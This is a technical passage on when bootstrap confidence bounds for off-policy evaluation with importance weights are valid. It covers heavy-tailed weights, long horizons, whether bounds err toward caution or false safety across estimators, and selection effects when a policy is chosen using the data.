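When the variance σ² is finite, √n(X̄ − V)/σ converges to a standard normal by the central limit theorem. Cavaliere, Fanelli and Georgiev (2025), in *Bootstrap Diagnostic Tests*, recall Singh's 1981 result that √n(X̄* − X̄)/s, with s the sample standard deviation, has the same limit. A resample consists of n independent draws from a population with variance s², which converges to σ². The largest squared observation also becomes a vanishing share of the sum of squares, so the central limit theorem applies to the resample mean X̄* too.

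Convergence can be very slow when the variance is barely finite. Cavaliere and colleagues derive an upper bound on the gap between the bootstrap distribution and the normal distribution. The bound shrinks like 1/√n if α is above 3, but only roughly like n^(−0.3) at α = 2.5 and n^(−0.07) at α = 2.1. At α = 2.1, making the bound ten times smaller would take about 10¹⁴ times as much data. The bootstrap also loses its usual advantage over the normal approximation. Kinateder (1990), in *An Invariance Principle Applicable to the Bootstrap*, cites a result by Peter Hall that the bootstrap is generally no more accurate than that approximation when the variance is finite but the third moment is infinite.

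### Sums with infinite variance

For α between 1 and 2, a generalized central limit theorem takes over. Choose aₙ so that, on average, one observation in a sample of n exceeds it, meaning nP(X > aₙ) = 1. This makes aₙ grow like n^(1/α), up to slowly varying factors. Then

(1/aₙ) Σ(Xᵢ − V) → a stable law with index α

The error of the average therefore shrinks like n^(1/α − 1). At α = 1.5 this is n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of four. When the observations cannot be negative, the stable law is completely skewed, with a heavy right tail that has the same index α as the data and a very light left tail.

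The largest observation is also of order aₙ. More precisely, the k-th largest observation divided by aₙ behaves in large samples like Γₖ^(−1/α), where Γₖ is the sum of k independent exponential variables with mean 1. The total ΣXᵢ is of order n, so the largest observation is a small part of it, but it is of the same order as the total's deviation from nV, which a confidence bound has to account for.

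Weights with P(W > t) = (3t)^(−1.5) for t above 1/3 have a mean of 1 and a tail index of α = 1.5. In half of all samples of 1,000, the largest weight is above 43 and contributes more than 0.04 to the average. Even in larger samples, its square remains a substantial part of the sum of squares. In the limit, that sum is on average only 2/(2 − α) times the largest square, which is four times at α = 1.5.

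### A bootstrap distribution that depends on the sample

Athreya (1987), in *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, proved that the bootstrap distribution of the normalized mean has a random limit, rather than converging to the stable law or any other fixed distribution. Two analysts with separate, enormous data sets from the same behaviour policy would therefore obtain different bootstrap distributions, and collecting more data would not eliminate the difference.

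The reason becomes clearer if we count how often each observation appears in a resample. If observation i appears Mᵢ times, then

n(X̄* − X̄) = Σ Xᵢ(Mᵢ − 1)

This identity is exact. Each count has a binomial distribution with n draws and probability 1/n, which is close to a Poisson distribution with mean 1 when n is large. The chance that a given observation is missing is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which tends to 1/e, or 37%. (In the five-number example, 2.56 was missing from 33% of resamples.)

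With light tails, thousands of observations contribute similar amounts and the randomness of the counts averages out. With α below 2 it does not. Knight (1989), in *On the Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, gave a second proof of Athreya's theorem, based on a representation of the limit. For non-negative data, it is

(n/aₙ)(X̄* − X̄) → Σ Γₖ^(−1/α) (Mₖ − 1), with Γ₁, Γ₂, … held fixed

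where the Mₖ are independent Poisson(1) counts. The data set fixes the Γₖ, which are the sizes of its extremes, and only the counts vary between resamples. Between real data sets, the sizes vary. *Bootstrapping the Mean Vector for the Observations in the Domain of Attraction* (2015) makes the same point by saying that a valid bootstrap would need every count to be 1. A new data set would bring new extremes, once each, whereas a resample repeats or omits the old ones.

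Suppose two analysts each collect 1,000 of the weights described above. The largest weight is 149 in one sample and 19 in the other. The largest weight is above 149 in a tenth of samples and below 19 in another tenth, so neither result is rare. The largest weight alone moves the resampled average as follows.

| Copies in the resample | Share of resamples | Shift if the largest weight is 149 | Shift if the largest weight is 19 |
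|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | −0.149 | −0.019 |
| 1 | 37% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 18% | +0.149 | +0.019 |
| 3 or more | 8% | +0.298 or more | +0.038 or more |

Both analysts evaluate the same target policy with the same amount of data, so their estimation errors have the same true distribution, but their bootstrap distributions are very different. With a million trajectories each, the corresponding shifts and the typical estimation error would all be ten times smaller, and the ratio of about eight between the two columns would remain.

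Dividing X̄* − X̄ by the original sample's standard deviation still leaves the limit random, as the formula that Cavaliere and colleagues give for symmetric data shows. Drawing much smaller resamples can remove this randomness, but it reduces precision.

A bootstrap bound can still be valid when the bootstrap distribution has a random limit. *Inference under random limit bootstrap measures* (2019) proves this for bootstrap p-values, mainly on the condition that the random limits, averaged over data sets, give the true limit distribution. The ordinary bootstrap of a heavy-tailed mean does not meet this condition. For symmetric data, a lemma by Kinateder implies that the averaged limit is the correct stable law scaled by (E|M − 1|^α)^(1/α), where M is a Poisson(1) count. At α = 1.5 this factor is 0.89, so the averaged distribution is too narrow. For non-negative data, even the shape is wrong,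 because a resample can omit the largest weight. Its mean then drops sharply, which gives the averaged limit a heavy left tail that the true error distribution does not have.

### Which distributions have a bootstrap limit?

Whether infinite variance makes the bootstrap fail depends on the sense in which it is meant to work. *Necessary Conditions for the Bootstrap of the Mean* (Giné and Zinn, 1989) proves a necessary condition for each of two senses. For the bootstrap to work almost surely, meaning along practically every infinite sequence of observations as the sample grows, the second moment must be finite. For it to work in probability, meaning that a bad result is unlikely at each large n, the data must be in the domain of attraction of the normal law, which means that their sums have a normal limit under some scaling, not necessarily √n.

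The second condition is slightly weaker. *Wild bootstrap of the mean in the infinite variance case* (Cavaliere, Georgiev and Taylor, 2011) gives the example of Student's t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, whose variance is infinite but whose sums are asymptotically normal with the scaling √(n log n). The same can happen with importance weights. If propensities are uniform between 0 and 1 (α = 2), the second moment of the weights below t grows only like ln t, which is slow enough for a normal limit, so the bootstrap works in probability.

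It may not work well at realistic sample sizes, though. In that example, the square of a typical largest weight is about 1/ln(n/2) of the sum of squares, which is still 12% with 10,000 observations.

Hall (1990), in *Asymptotic Properties of the Bootstrap for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, found that the bootstrap distribution converges to a fixed limit, whether or not that limit is correct, in only two cases. In the first, the data are in the normal domain of attraction and the limit is normal. In the second, the tail is slowly varying, falling more slowly than any power law, and the limit is Poisson. For tails between these two cases, a few extreme values determine how the bootstrap distribution behaves.

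Importance weights cannot have slowly varying tails, because their mean is finite, but a finite sample can still look like Hall's Poisson case. In the typical sample of 10,000 trajectories from the 50-step, two-action example, one weight of 20.5 makes up 68% of the total. A resampled average is therefore roughly 0.001 plus 0.002 for each copy of that trajectory in the resample. More than 99% of resampled averages are below 0.01, although the true average weight is 1.

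### Is validity "straightforward" for importance sampling?

Kostrikov and Nachum (2020), in *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, study the bootstrap for the direct method, which evaluates the target policy in a model fitted to the data or by an equivalent calculation. The method's estimate is a complicated function of the data, and they prove that the bootstrap is valid for it under conditions they call strong. They use F for the rule that turns a distribution of data into an estimate, and they describe validity for importance sampling as "straightforward, since the functional F in this case is the standard mean".

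The mean is the easiest case for smoothness because it is linear in the distribution. But the proof of the paper's theorem also requires the linear approximation to F to have a positive, finite variance. For a mean, this approximation is X − V, so the importance-weighted return must have a finite variance.

In their setting for the direct method, bounded rewards and a minimum frequency for every relevant state and action guarantee this. Bounded rewards alone are not enough for importance sampling. In the Gaussian example, if the target policy has more than twice the behaviour policy's variance and the return does not shrink as the weight grows, α is below 2 and the bootstrap is inconsistent. Their claim is correct only under the added condition that the variance is finite, or at least that the distribution is in the domain of attraction of the normal distribution.

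Their continuous-control experiments meet the condition. The target policy has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the policy that collected the data has the same centre and a standard deviation of 0.5 or 0.75. The one-step ratio therefore never exceeds 5 or 7.5 per action dimension, and the simulated tasks have a maximum length, so the trajectory weights are bounded. Even so, the bootstrapped importance sampling intervals were sometimes so far off that they fell completely outside the plotted range. Consistency is a large-sample property, so it doesn't guarantee accurate intervals from 10 or 100 trajectories. The bound on the weights is also very large: at least 5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁰, over 50 steps with two action dimensions.

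### When the horizon grows with the data

Consistency theorems usually fix the distribution and let n grow, which can be misleading in cases like the 50-step example. We can instead let the distribution change with n, so that the problem becomes harder as the data accumulate. Statisticians call such a sequence of samples a triangular array. Mammen (1992), in *Bootstrap, wild bootstrap, and asymptotic normality*, takes this approach partly to make it easier to judge whether a large-sample result applies at a given n.

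Mammen proves that, for an average of independent and identically distributed terms, the bootstrap is consistent if and only if the normal approximation with estimated variance is. Both require the largest term to be of smaller order than the random variation of the sum, whether the variance is finite or infinite. When the normal approximation fails, the bootstrap therefore fails too, at least asymptotically. Del Barrio et al. (1999), in *Necessary conditions for the bootstrap of the mean of a triangular array*, extend the necessary part of the theorem to resamples of any size. If the bootstrap distribution has a limit in probability, individual terms must be negligible and a central limit theorem must hold for a rescaled part of the array.

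One of Mammen's counterexamples can be restated in policy terms. Suppose a data set has n trajectories and only one kind of trajectory earns a reward. The behaviour policy produces that kind with probability 1/n, and its importance-weighted return is n. The target policy's performance is then 1, and the importance sampling estimate equals the number of rewarded trajectories in the data, which is approximately Poisson(1). The variance is finite at every n, but about 37% of data sets contain no rewarded trajectory, so all their resampled estimates are zero. If a data set contains three, its resampled estimates approximately follow a Poisson distribution with mean 3 instead of 1.

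For long horizons, Kabluchko (2009), in *Limiting Distributions for Sums of Independent Random Products*, provides the most informative result. The paper is not about policies, but it studies sums of N independent products, each with T independent factors, and a trajectory's importance weight is such a product if the steps are independent. N grows exponentially with the horizon, as e^(cT). Write ρ for the one-step ratio and φ(t) = ln E[ρ^t]. The behaviour of the sum changes at two values of c:

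c₁ = φ′(1) − φ(1) and c₂ = 2φ′(2) − φ(2)

The average weight converges to its true mean only if c is above c₁. The central limit theorem holds with the true variance if c is above c₂. Below c₂ the limit is not normal, so the bootstrap is inconsistent by Mammen's theorem.

For importance weights, φ(1) is zero and c₁ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence per step, so the first threshold agrees with the sample size of about exp(L) from Chatterjee and Diaconis. In the second threshold, c₂ is the divergence per step from the behaviour policy of a distribution that draws trajectories with probability proportional to w² times their probability under the behaviour policy. Trajectories drawn this way are the ones that make up the second moment.

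In the two-action example, c₁ is 0.368 and c₂ is 0.627. Leaving out factors that grow more slowly than exponentially, the thresholds are:

| Steps | Trajectories for the average weight to converge | Trajectories for a normal limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 530 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 280,000 |
| 50 | 100 million | 40 trillion |

Over a wide range of sample sizes, the estimate is accurate but the bootstrap misstates its error. At 50 steps, this range runs from about 100 million to 40 trillion trajectories. An analyst who checked only that the average weight was close to 1 would not notice the problem.

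Kabluchko also shows that below c₂, the limit is typically a completely skewed stable law whose index α solves αφ′(α) − φ(α) = c. At 50 steps, this gives α ≈ 1.2 for ten billion trajectories and α ≈ 0.6 for 10,000. At these sample sizes, a bounded weight with all its moments finite therefore behaves like one with infinite variance or even an infinite mean. When the one-step ratio takes only two values, as here, the rescaled sums move among a family of related non-normal distributions as T grows instead of converging to a stable law, but the bootstrap is still inconsistent.

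These calculations assume that the ratios at different steps are independent and identically distributed. In a real decision process, the ratios depend on the states visited, so the thresholds are only a rough guide to the required sample size.

### A fixed sample with a huge variance

The ordinary theorem still holds for a fixed pair of policies and a fixed horizon, so if the variance is finite, the bootstrap becomes accurate as the sample size n grows. But the theorem gives no bound on how large n must be, and no single n is large enough for every pair of policies with finite variance.

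*On the uniform asymptotic validity of subsampling and the bootstrap* (Romano and Shaikh, 2012) describes this as the difference between pointwise and uniform validity. A method is pointwise valid if its coverage reaches the nominal level for each fixed distribution as the sample size n grows. If it is only pointwise valid, its coverage still falls short by at least some fixed amount at arbitrarily large n, for distributions that may change with n. Uniform validity rules this out. For a mean, it requires uniform integrability, which roughly means that observations many standard deviations from the mean contribute little to the variance, with the same limit on their contribution for every distribution considered.

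The two-action example violates this condition if the horizon can be arbitrarily long. At 50 steps, about 88% of the second moment comes from trajectories that take the first action at least 49 times. Their weights are more than two million standard deviations above the mean, and the behaviour policy produces them with probability about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. A sample of 10,000 will practically never contain one, so the sample variance contains almost no information about the true variance.

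There is one guarantee for a fixed n, but it concerns only the gap between the bootstrap distribution and a normal distribution. The Berry–Esseen theorem, which Cavaliere and colleagues use for their convergence rates, limits this gap to a universal constant, slightly below one half, times

Σ|Xᵢ − X̄|³ / [Σ(Xᵢ − X̄)²]^(3/2)

This ratio is 1/√n if all deviations are the same size and approaches 1 if a single observation dominates. With 10,000 observations, it is at best 0.01. In the typical 50-step sample, it is 0.95, so the theorem allows a gap of almost one half, which is practically no guarantee. A small ratio would not prove that a bound is valid, since the sample may have missed the important trajectories.

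Cavaliere and colleagues turn this comparison with the normal distribution into a test. The analyst draws a small number of resampled estimates, standardizes them, and tests them for normality. If the data's tail is heavy enough that the bootstrap distribution has a random limit, the probability of rejection tends to 1 as the sample and the number of resamples grow. If a moment of order slightly above two is finite, the test result becomes independent of the data in large samples, so running the test first does not distort a confidence bound computed afterward.

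The test works only if the number of resamples grows slowly with the number of trajectories, n. One suggested safe choice is ln(n), which gives only about nine resamples for 10,000 trajectories, so the test may have little power in practice. Its null hypothesis is also that the normal limit holds, so unlike the test by Ma and colleagues, it assumes the bootstrap works unless there is evidence against it.

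## Does the bound err towards caution or towards false safety?

When the bootstrap is inconsistent, a lower bound's error rate may settle above or below δ, depending partly on the sign of the rare, extreme importance-weighted returns. A lower bound is wrong only when it is higher than the policy's true performance. If the extreme returns are positive, a sample that misses them gives an estimate that is too low, so the bound is usually correct. If they are negative, the estimate is too high and the bound is usually wrong.

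### A weight of 1,000

Suppose each trajectory has one step, and the target policy always takes an action that the behaviour policy takes with probability 0.001. A trajectory with this action, called a hit, has an importance weight of 1,000, and every other trajectory has a weight of 0. An analyst uses the percentile bootstrap to compute a 95% lower bound from 200 trajectories.

If the action always returns +1, the target policy's performance is 1 and each hit adds 1,000/200 = 5 to the estimate. If it always returns −1, the performance is −1 and each hit subtracts 5.

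| Hits | Share of data sets | Estimate (return +1) | Bound (return +1) | Estimate (return −1) | Bound (return −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, wrong |
| 1 | 16.4% | 5 | 0 | −5 | −15 |
| 2 | 1.6% | 10 | 0 | −10 | −25 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 15 | 5, wrong | −15 | −30 |

With a return of +1, a single hit makes the estimate five times too high, but the bound is still 0 because 37% of resamples don't contain the hit and the 5% quantile falls among them. With two hits, 13% of resamples contain neither, so the bound is still 0. With three, only 4.9% contain none, which is just under 5%, so the bound rises above 0. The bound is therefore wrong only when a data set has three or more hits, which happens about 0.1% of the time.

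With a return of −1, the bound is wrong whenever there is no hit, which happens in 82% of data sets. Changing the bootstrap method would not help, because all 200 importance-weighted returns are zero in those data sets. The percentile, basic, BCa and studentized bounds are therefore all zero, as is the bound from Student's t-test.

The bootstrap would work here with enough data. But as in Mammen's counterexample, it is inconsistent if the rare action becomes rarer as the data grow. If the behaviour policy took the action with probability 0.2/n, the error rates would stay at about 0.1% and 82% however large n became, so the bound from an inconsistent bootstrap can be either very safe or very unsafe.

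The safe bound is not very useful, though, because it is zero in 99.9% of data sets. The policy would almost never pass a safety test with a positive baseline.

The same thing happens over long horizons. *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection* (Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill) describes a task that randomly assigns the agent to a chain of either 2 or 80 steps. One action earns a reward of 1 per step in the short chain, and the other earns 1 per step in the long chain. The behaviour policy picks each action with equal probability. A target policy that takes the second action 99% of the time earns about 39.6 on average, but its median importance sampling estimate in the paper's simulations was 0.01. As in the 50-step example, almost all of the estimator's expected value comes from long trajectories that the behaviour policy almost never produces.

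### Skewness and the standard error

For milder skewness, a formula gives the size of the effect. Hesterberg points out that when data are skewed to the right, the sample mean and its standard error are positively correlated. Both are too low when a sample has too few large values and too high when it has too many. In the second case, the larger standard error pulls a t-type lower bound back down.

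Consider the bound V̂ − z·s, where s is the estimated standard error and z is now the positive normal quantile, 1.645 for δ = 5%. The bound is correct when t = (V̂ − V)/s is at most z. Hesterberg gives the first terms of an Edgeworth expansion, which corrects the normal approximation for skewness. Applied to this bound, it gives

coverage ≈ 1 − δ + γ(2z² + 1)φ(z) / (6√n)

where γ is the skewness of the importance-weighted returns and φ is the standard normal density. For z = 1.645, 2z² + 1 is 6.41 and φ(z) is 0.103. With γ = 1.41 and n = 20, the last term is

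1.41 × 6.41 × 0.103 / (6 × 4.47) ≈ 0.035

Coverage is about 98.5%, so the error rate is 1.5% instead of 5%. If the skewness were −1.41, the error rate would be 8.5%. With 2,000 trajectories, these error rates would be 4.7% and 5.3%, respectively.

The caution comes from estimating the standard error. If the analyst knew the true standard error, the corresponding expansion would be 1 − δ − γ(z² − 1)φ(z)/(6√n), and the error rate with γ = 1.41 would be 5.9%. Right skew would then make the lower bound slightly unsafe, because the performance estimate is sometimes far too high and the standard error would not rise with it to compensate.

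*Explicit non-asymptotic bounds for the distance to the first-order Edgeworth expansion* (2021) explains that these effects of skewness cancel out in two-sided tests. With 20 trajectories, a two-sided 90% interval would miss 1.5% of the time at one end and 8.5% at the other, which adds up to the nominal 10%.

The formula requires finite skewness, so it does not apply when the tail index α is below 3. It also fails when the skewness is large compared with √n. In the example with the weight of 1,000, the skewness is 31.6, and for 200 trajectories the formula gives the right sign for the coverage error but a meaningless size. It gives a coverage of 120% with a return of +1 and 70% with a return of −1, where the true coverage is 18%.

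### What BCa changes

To remove the caution, a lower bound for right-skewed data has to move up. Write κ for γ/(6√n). From Hesterberg's approximations, the different bounds lie the following distances below the estimate, in standard errors:

| Bound | Distance below the estimate | With γ = 1.41 and n = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Student's t, in large samples | z | 1.64 |
| Percentile | z − κ(z² − 1) | 1.56 |
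| Corrected for skewness | z − κ(2z² + 1) | 1.31 |

At this error rate, the percentile method makes only about a quarter of the necessary correction, and BCa adds the rest. For a mean, BCa's bias term and acceleration are both approximately κ, so the BCa formula adds κ(z² + 2) to the κ(z² − 1) that the percentile method already includes. In the example, BCa would use the 8% quantile of the resampled means instead of the 5% quantile.

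Thomas and colleagues chose BCa for this reason. They observe that heavy upper tails can make the t-test overly conservative, and they illustrate the correction with a gamma distribution whose skewness is 1.41. BCa stayed near the nominal 5% in that example. They describe the distribution's upper tail as similar to that of importance-weighted returns, but the comparison favours BCa because a gamma distribution has a light tail and all its moments are finite.

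With a heavier tail, BCa can overshoot. The error rates below come from enumerating the possible numbers of hits in the example with the weight of 1,000. A resampled mean equal to the original estimate counts as half below it. Owen (2025) uses this convention for samples of two observations in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*.

| Trajectories | Student's t (return +1) | Percentile (return +1) | BCa (return +1) | All three (return −1) |
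|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | below 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 82% |
| 900 | 0.2% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 41% |
| 1,900 | 1.3% | 4.4% | 12.5% | 15% |

With 1,900 trajectories, the expected number of hits is 1.9. If a data set has four, the percentile bound corresponds to one hit, or 0.53, which is correctly below the true value of 1. BCa instead uses the 9.5% quantile, which corresponds to two hits, or 1.05, so its bound is too high. At least four hits occur in 12.5% of data sets, so this is BCa's error rate. In these data sets, the estimate is already too high, and BCa removes part of the margin that would have protected the analyst.

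BCa's error rate depends on how ties are counted. If only resampled means strictly below the estimate count towards the bias term, as in the pseudocode by Thomas and colleagues, the rate with 1,900 trajectories is also 4.4%. Real returns usually vary, so exact ties are rarer and the half-count is probably the better guide. A positive tail does not guarantee a cautious bound. In the table, even the percentile bound's error rate exceeds 5% with 900 trajectories, because three hits are no longer rare at that sample size and the bound after three hits is 1.11.

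Owen reports that BCa intervals cover the mean much too rarely in small samples. For ten observations from the right-skewed exponential distribution, a nominal 95% interval contained the mean 87.7% of the time, compared with 90.0% for Student's t. These two-sided figures don't show that BCa *lower* bounds fail. In Hesterberg's simulations with exponential data, the upper limit fell below the mean too often for every method, and the lower limit fell above it too rarely for most. Multiplying the data by −1 swaps the two ends, so the lower bound then has the high error rate. A BCa bound also cannot fall below the smallest recorded value, since it is a quantile of resampled means. This is harmless when the smallest possible value is zero, but dangerous when the worst outcomes are missing from the data.

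### Rescaling returns

Whether importance-weighted returns are positive often depends on an arbitrary choice of units. A task can reward progress or charge for delay, and the best policy may be the same in both versions. Thomas and colleagues rescale every return to lie between 0 and 1:

R′ = (R − R₋) / (R₊ − R₋)

where R₋ and R₊ are lower and upper limits on the return. They do this because their concentration inequality requires non-negative values, but it also changes the behaviour of bootstrap bounds. Dividing by the range only changes the units. Subtracting R₋ puts the whole heavy tail on the positive side.

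Converting the rescaled estimate back to the original units shows why this helps. With w̄ for the average weight in the sample, the estimate becomes

(1/n) Σ wᵢRᵢ + (1 − w̄) R₋

If w̄ is below 1, the shortfall 1 − w̄ represents part of the target policy's probability that the sample missed. The ordinary estimator in effect assigns this part a return of zero, while the rescaled estimator assigns it the worst possible return. The two estimators are identical if the worst possible return is zero.

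In the example with a return of −1, setting R₋ = −1 makes every rescaled return zero. The estimate and the bound are then both −1 in the original units, and the error rate falls from 82% to zero.

Hanna and colleagues encountered this problem in preliminary experiments, where bootstrapping with importance sampling gave overconfident bounds when they did not normalize returns. They therefore normalized returns in all the experiments they report. One of their tasks is Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to reach the top of a hill and receives a reward of −1 per step until it arrives, so every achievable return is below zero. Suppose that every trajectory returns −35, the worst possible return is −100, and the average weight in the sample is 0.003, as in the 50-step example. The estimate would be −0.1 without normalization and −99.8 with it. Both are far from −35, but only −99.8 errs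 towards caution, because it is below the true value.

The limit R₋ has to come from knowledge of the task. Using the smallest recorded return instead would bring back the problem, because a disaster that the behaviour policy has not yet produced could have a negative rescaled return and a huge weight. A lower R₋ also lowers the estimate whenever w̄ is below 1, so in a task where an accident carries a very large penalty, the analyst may need far more data before the bound rises to a useful level.

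### Costs and safety violations

Some safety tests measure harm instead of reward. For example, a user might require that a policy break some limit in at most 1% of trajectories. This test needs an upper bound on the violation rate, or equivalently a lower bound on its negative. Weighting each recorded violation by its importance weight gives the violation estimates a heavy upper tail, and a sample that misses this tail can make the policy look safer than it is.

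If the rare action in the earlier example always causes a violation, the target policy's violation rate is 100%, but in 82% of data sets the estimated rate and its upper bound are both zero. This is equivalent to the case with a return of −1, and it is easy to overlook because costs are positive numbers.

One remedy is to estimate the probability that a trajectory has *no* violation, compute a lower bound on that probability, and subtract the bound from 1. Any probability missing from the estimate then counts as a violation. The usual drawback is that even if the rare action is perfectly safe, the percentile method gives an upper bound of 100% on the violation rate in 99.9% of data sets, so the policy fails the test.

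### Signed terms in doubly robust estimators

Rescaling returns does not settle the sign for estimators that also use a model. A doubly robust estimator starts from a model's prediction and uses importance weights to correct the errors. In a problem with one step, each trajectory contributes

v̂ + w(R − q̂)

where q̂ is the predicted return of the recorded action and v̂ is the average prediction for the actions the target policy would take. The weight multiplies a prediction error, which can be negative even if every return lies between 0 and 1.

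Suppose the rare action returns +1 and the model predicts 0.5. If the rare action doesn't appear in the data, the estimate and the bound are both 0.5, which is cautious. If the model predicts 2 instead, both are 2, and the bound is too high in 82% of data sets, as it was with a return of −1. The missing probability is now assigned the model's predicted return, so when that prediction is too high, the heavy tail falls on the side where missing it makes the bound too high.

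The weighted doubly robust estimator that Hanna and colleagues bootstrap has such signed terms at every step, with self-normalized weights. Their Mountain Car model is pessimistic about actions missing from the data. It assumes that an untried action leaves the car where it is, which wastes a step. They recommend such conservative assumptions for bounds that use the model alone, and the same reasoning supports them here. But such a model can still be too optimistic about rare actions that appear once or twice in the data.

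### The pull of self-normalization

With self-normalized importance sampling, subtracting a constant from every return shifts the estimate by that constant, so this rescaling does not change the estimate's error. The estimator in effect treats the trajectories missing from the sample as having the same average return as the weighted trajectories in it. Whether this is cautious or optimistic depends on which trajectories are missing.

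With little data, this estimator is biased towards the behaviour policy's performance. On average, the estimate is too low when the target policy is better than the behaviour policy and too high when the target policy is worse. In the second case, any bound that follows the estimate is also too high.

Suppose the behaviour policy takes a harmful action once in 1,000 decisions and the target policy takes it half the time. The harmful action returns 0, while the alternative returns 0.9 on average with a standard deviation of 0.1. The behaviour policy's performance is then 0.899 and the target policy's is 0.45. With 200 trajectories, 82% of data sets do not contain the harmful action. In those data sets all the weights are equal, so the self-normalized estimate is the average recorded return, about 0.90. A 95% lower bound is about 0.89, which is twice the target policy's true performance.

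Ordinary importance sampling does much better here. Each weight is about 0.5, so the estimate is about 0.45. The estimator in effect treats the return on the missing half of the probability as zero, which happens to be what the harmful action returns.

The error matters less if the user only wants to know whether the target policy improves on the behaviour policy. Hanna and colleagues argue that the bias is harmless here, because a lower bound pulled towards the behaviour policy's performance will still be below it. In the example, the bound of 0.89 is below the baseline of 0.899, so the policy correctly fails the test. The bound reaches the baseline by chance in about 5% of data sets, so the test has roughly its nominal error rate even though the bound is almost always wrong.

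This protection depends on the baseline. If the user instead required a performance of at least 0.8, a policy with a true performance of 0.45 would pass in 82% of data sets.

Self-normalized estimates are not always pulled towards the behaviour policy's performance. In the task with two chains, Doroudi and colleagues also evaluated a policy that takes the first action 99% of the time and whose true performance is 1.39. The median self-normalized estimate was 1.98, far from the behaviour policy's 20.5. The long trajectories had negligible weights, so the estimate reflected only what the evaluated policy earns in the short chain.

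With different rewards in the long chain, this becomes a failure of the improvement test. If the first action gives a reward of −0.05 per step and the second gives 0, the behaviour policy's performance is −0.50 and the target policy's is −0.99. The self-normalized estimate is still about 1.98 and varies little between resamples, so the test would very likely approve the target policy even though it performs worse. Hanna and colleagues' argument covers the bias at very small sample sizes, where the weights have little influence, but not larger samples in which one kind of trajectory has almost all the weight.

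*Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) corrects for the bias explicitly in single-step problems with non-negative rewards. The method deducts an allowance for sampling error from the estimate, then multiplies the result by a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the two policies diverge. An analyst who knows the behaviour policy can compute this factor by simulating new actions for the recorded situations, without simulating rewards. The theorem assumes that one action in each situation earns 1 and all others earn 0. With the weights from the example of the harmful action, the factor is 0.51. It would reduce the estimate of 0.90 to about 0.455 before deductions, close to the target policy's true performance of 0.45. The factor works even when the harmful action is absent from the data because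 it depends on the action probabilities, which the analyst knows, and not on which actions were recorded.

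## What changes when the policy was chosen with the help of the data?

The error rates in the previous sections apply to a target policy that the analyst fixed before seeing the data. They may not hold for a learned policy, which an algorithm chose from many alternatives, usually for its high estimate on recorded trajectories. An estimate can be high because the policy is good or by chance, and choosing the highest one favours policies whose estimates are too high by chance, an effect known as the winner's curse. As a result, a method whose bound is almost always correct for each policy separately can be wrong most of the time for the chosen policy.

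### The best of many bounds

Thomas and colleagues use an example with two policies to explain the problem. Suppose the analyst tests both on the same data, with an error rate of δ for each test, and deploys one that passes. An error in either test can lead to a bad deployment, so the overall error rate can reach 2δ. For K policies the limit is Kδ, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − δ)^K.

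| Candidates | At least one wrong bound, if each fails 5% of the time | If each fails 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 1% |
| 100 | 99% | 10% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

The last column matters for importance sampling because, in the earlier example with a weight of 1,000 and a return of +1, the percentile bound from 200 trajectories was wrong only about 0.1% of the time. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses uniformly among 1,000 actions, every action returns +1, and 1,000 candidate policies each always take a different action. Each candidate on its own matches the earlier example, so its bound is wrong only if its action appears at least three times in the 200 trajectories. In 68% of data sets, at least one action appears that often, and the highest bound is then at least 5, although every candidate's true performance is 1.

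Heavy tails also make the errors larger. If 1,000 estimates have independent normal errors, the most overestimated is about 3.2 standard errors too high. If the errors have a right tail with α = 1.5, the largest of K errors grows like K^(1/α), so the largest of 1,000 is around 100 times the typical error.

The usual correction is to compute each bound at an error rate of δ/K, here 0.005%. With normal errors, this means subtracting 3.9 standard errors instead of 1.645. With the bootstrap, 2,000 resamples are too few to estimate a 0.005% quantile. Even with enough resamples, an action in the example would have to appear ten times before its bound rose above zero, so almost no policy would pass. If every action returned −1 instead, the correction would not help, because at least 800 of the 1,000 actions are missing from any data set of 200 trajectories, and their bounds would be zero, above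 the true value of −1, at any error rate.

Correlation between candidates reduces the problem. A thousand identical policies have the same bound, so choosing among them adds no error. If the 1,000 candidates were 100 groups of ten identical policies, the error rate in the example would fall from 68% to 11%, which is still about 100 times the rate for one policy. For normal errors, *Policy Learning with Confidence* (Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that subtracting √(2 ln p) + √(2 ln(1/δ)) standard errors is enough for all p bounds to hold at once, whatever the correlations. If all the errors come from J shared estimates, as when each policy divides one budget among J programmes, √J replaces √(2 ln p), however many policies there are.

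Candidates from a policy search are often small variations of each other, so the effective number of candidates may be far below the actual number. However, similar policies also give large weights to the same trajectories. If one of these trajectories had an unusually good outcome, all the similar candidates look good, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

### Raising the estimate without choosing better actions

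A learning algorithm usually adjusts action probabilities continuously instead of comparing a fixed list of policies. This lets it raise the estimate by changing the weights, even if the new actions are no better. *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) calls this propensity overfitting.

In their example, restated with rewards instead of losses, there are k types of visitor and k possible actions. For each type, one action earns 2 and the others earn 1. The behaviour policy chooses uniformly. Suppose no visitor type appears twice in the data. A policy that repeats the recorded action for every recorded type has a weight of k on every trajectory, so its estimate is at least k. With k = 1,000, the estimate is at least 1,000, although no policy can earn more than 2.

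A bootstrap bound does not detect this error. The matching action probably does not appear in a small sample, so every importance-weighted return is exactly 1,000. Every resampled mean is then also 1,000, and so is the percentile bound.

Subtracting 2 from every reward reverses the incentive. The matching action now earns 0 and the others −1, so the algorithm can get an estimate of 0 by choosing a policy that avoids every recorded action, which makes all the weights zero. The best policy's performance is also 0, and the data cannot be used to tell the two policies apart.

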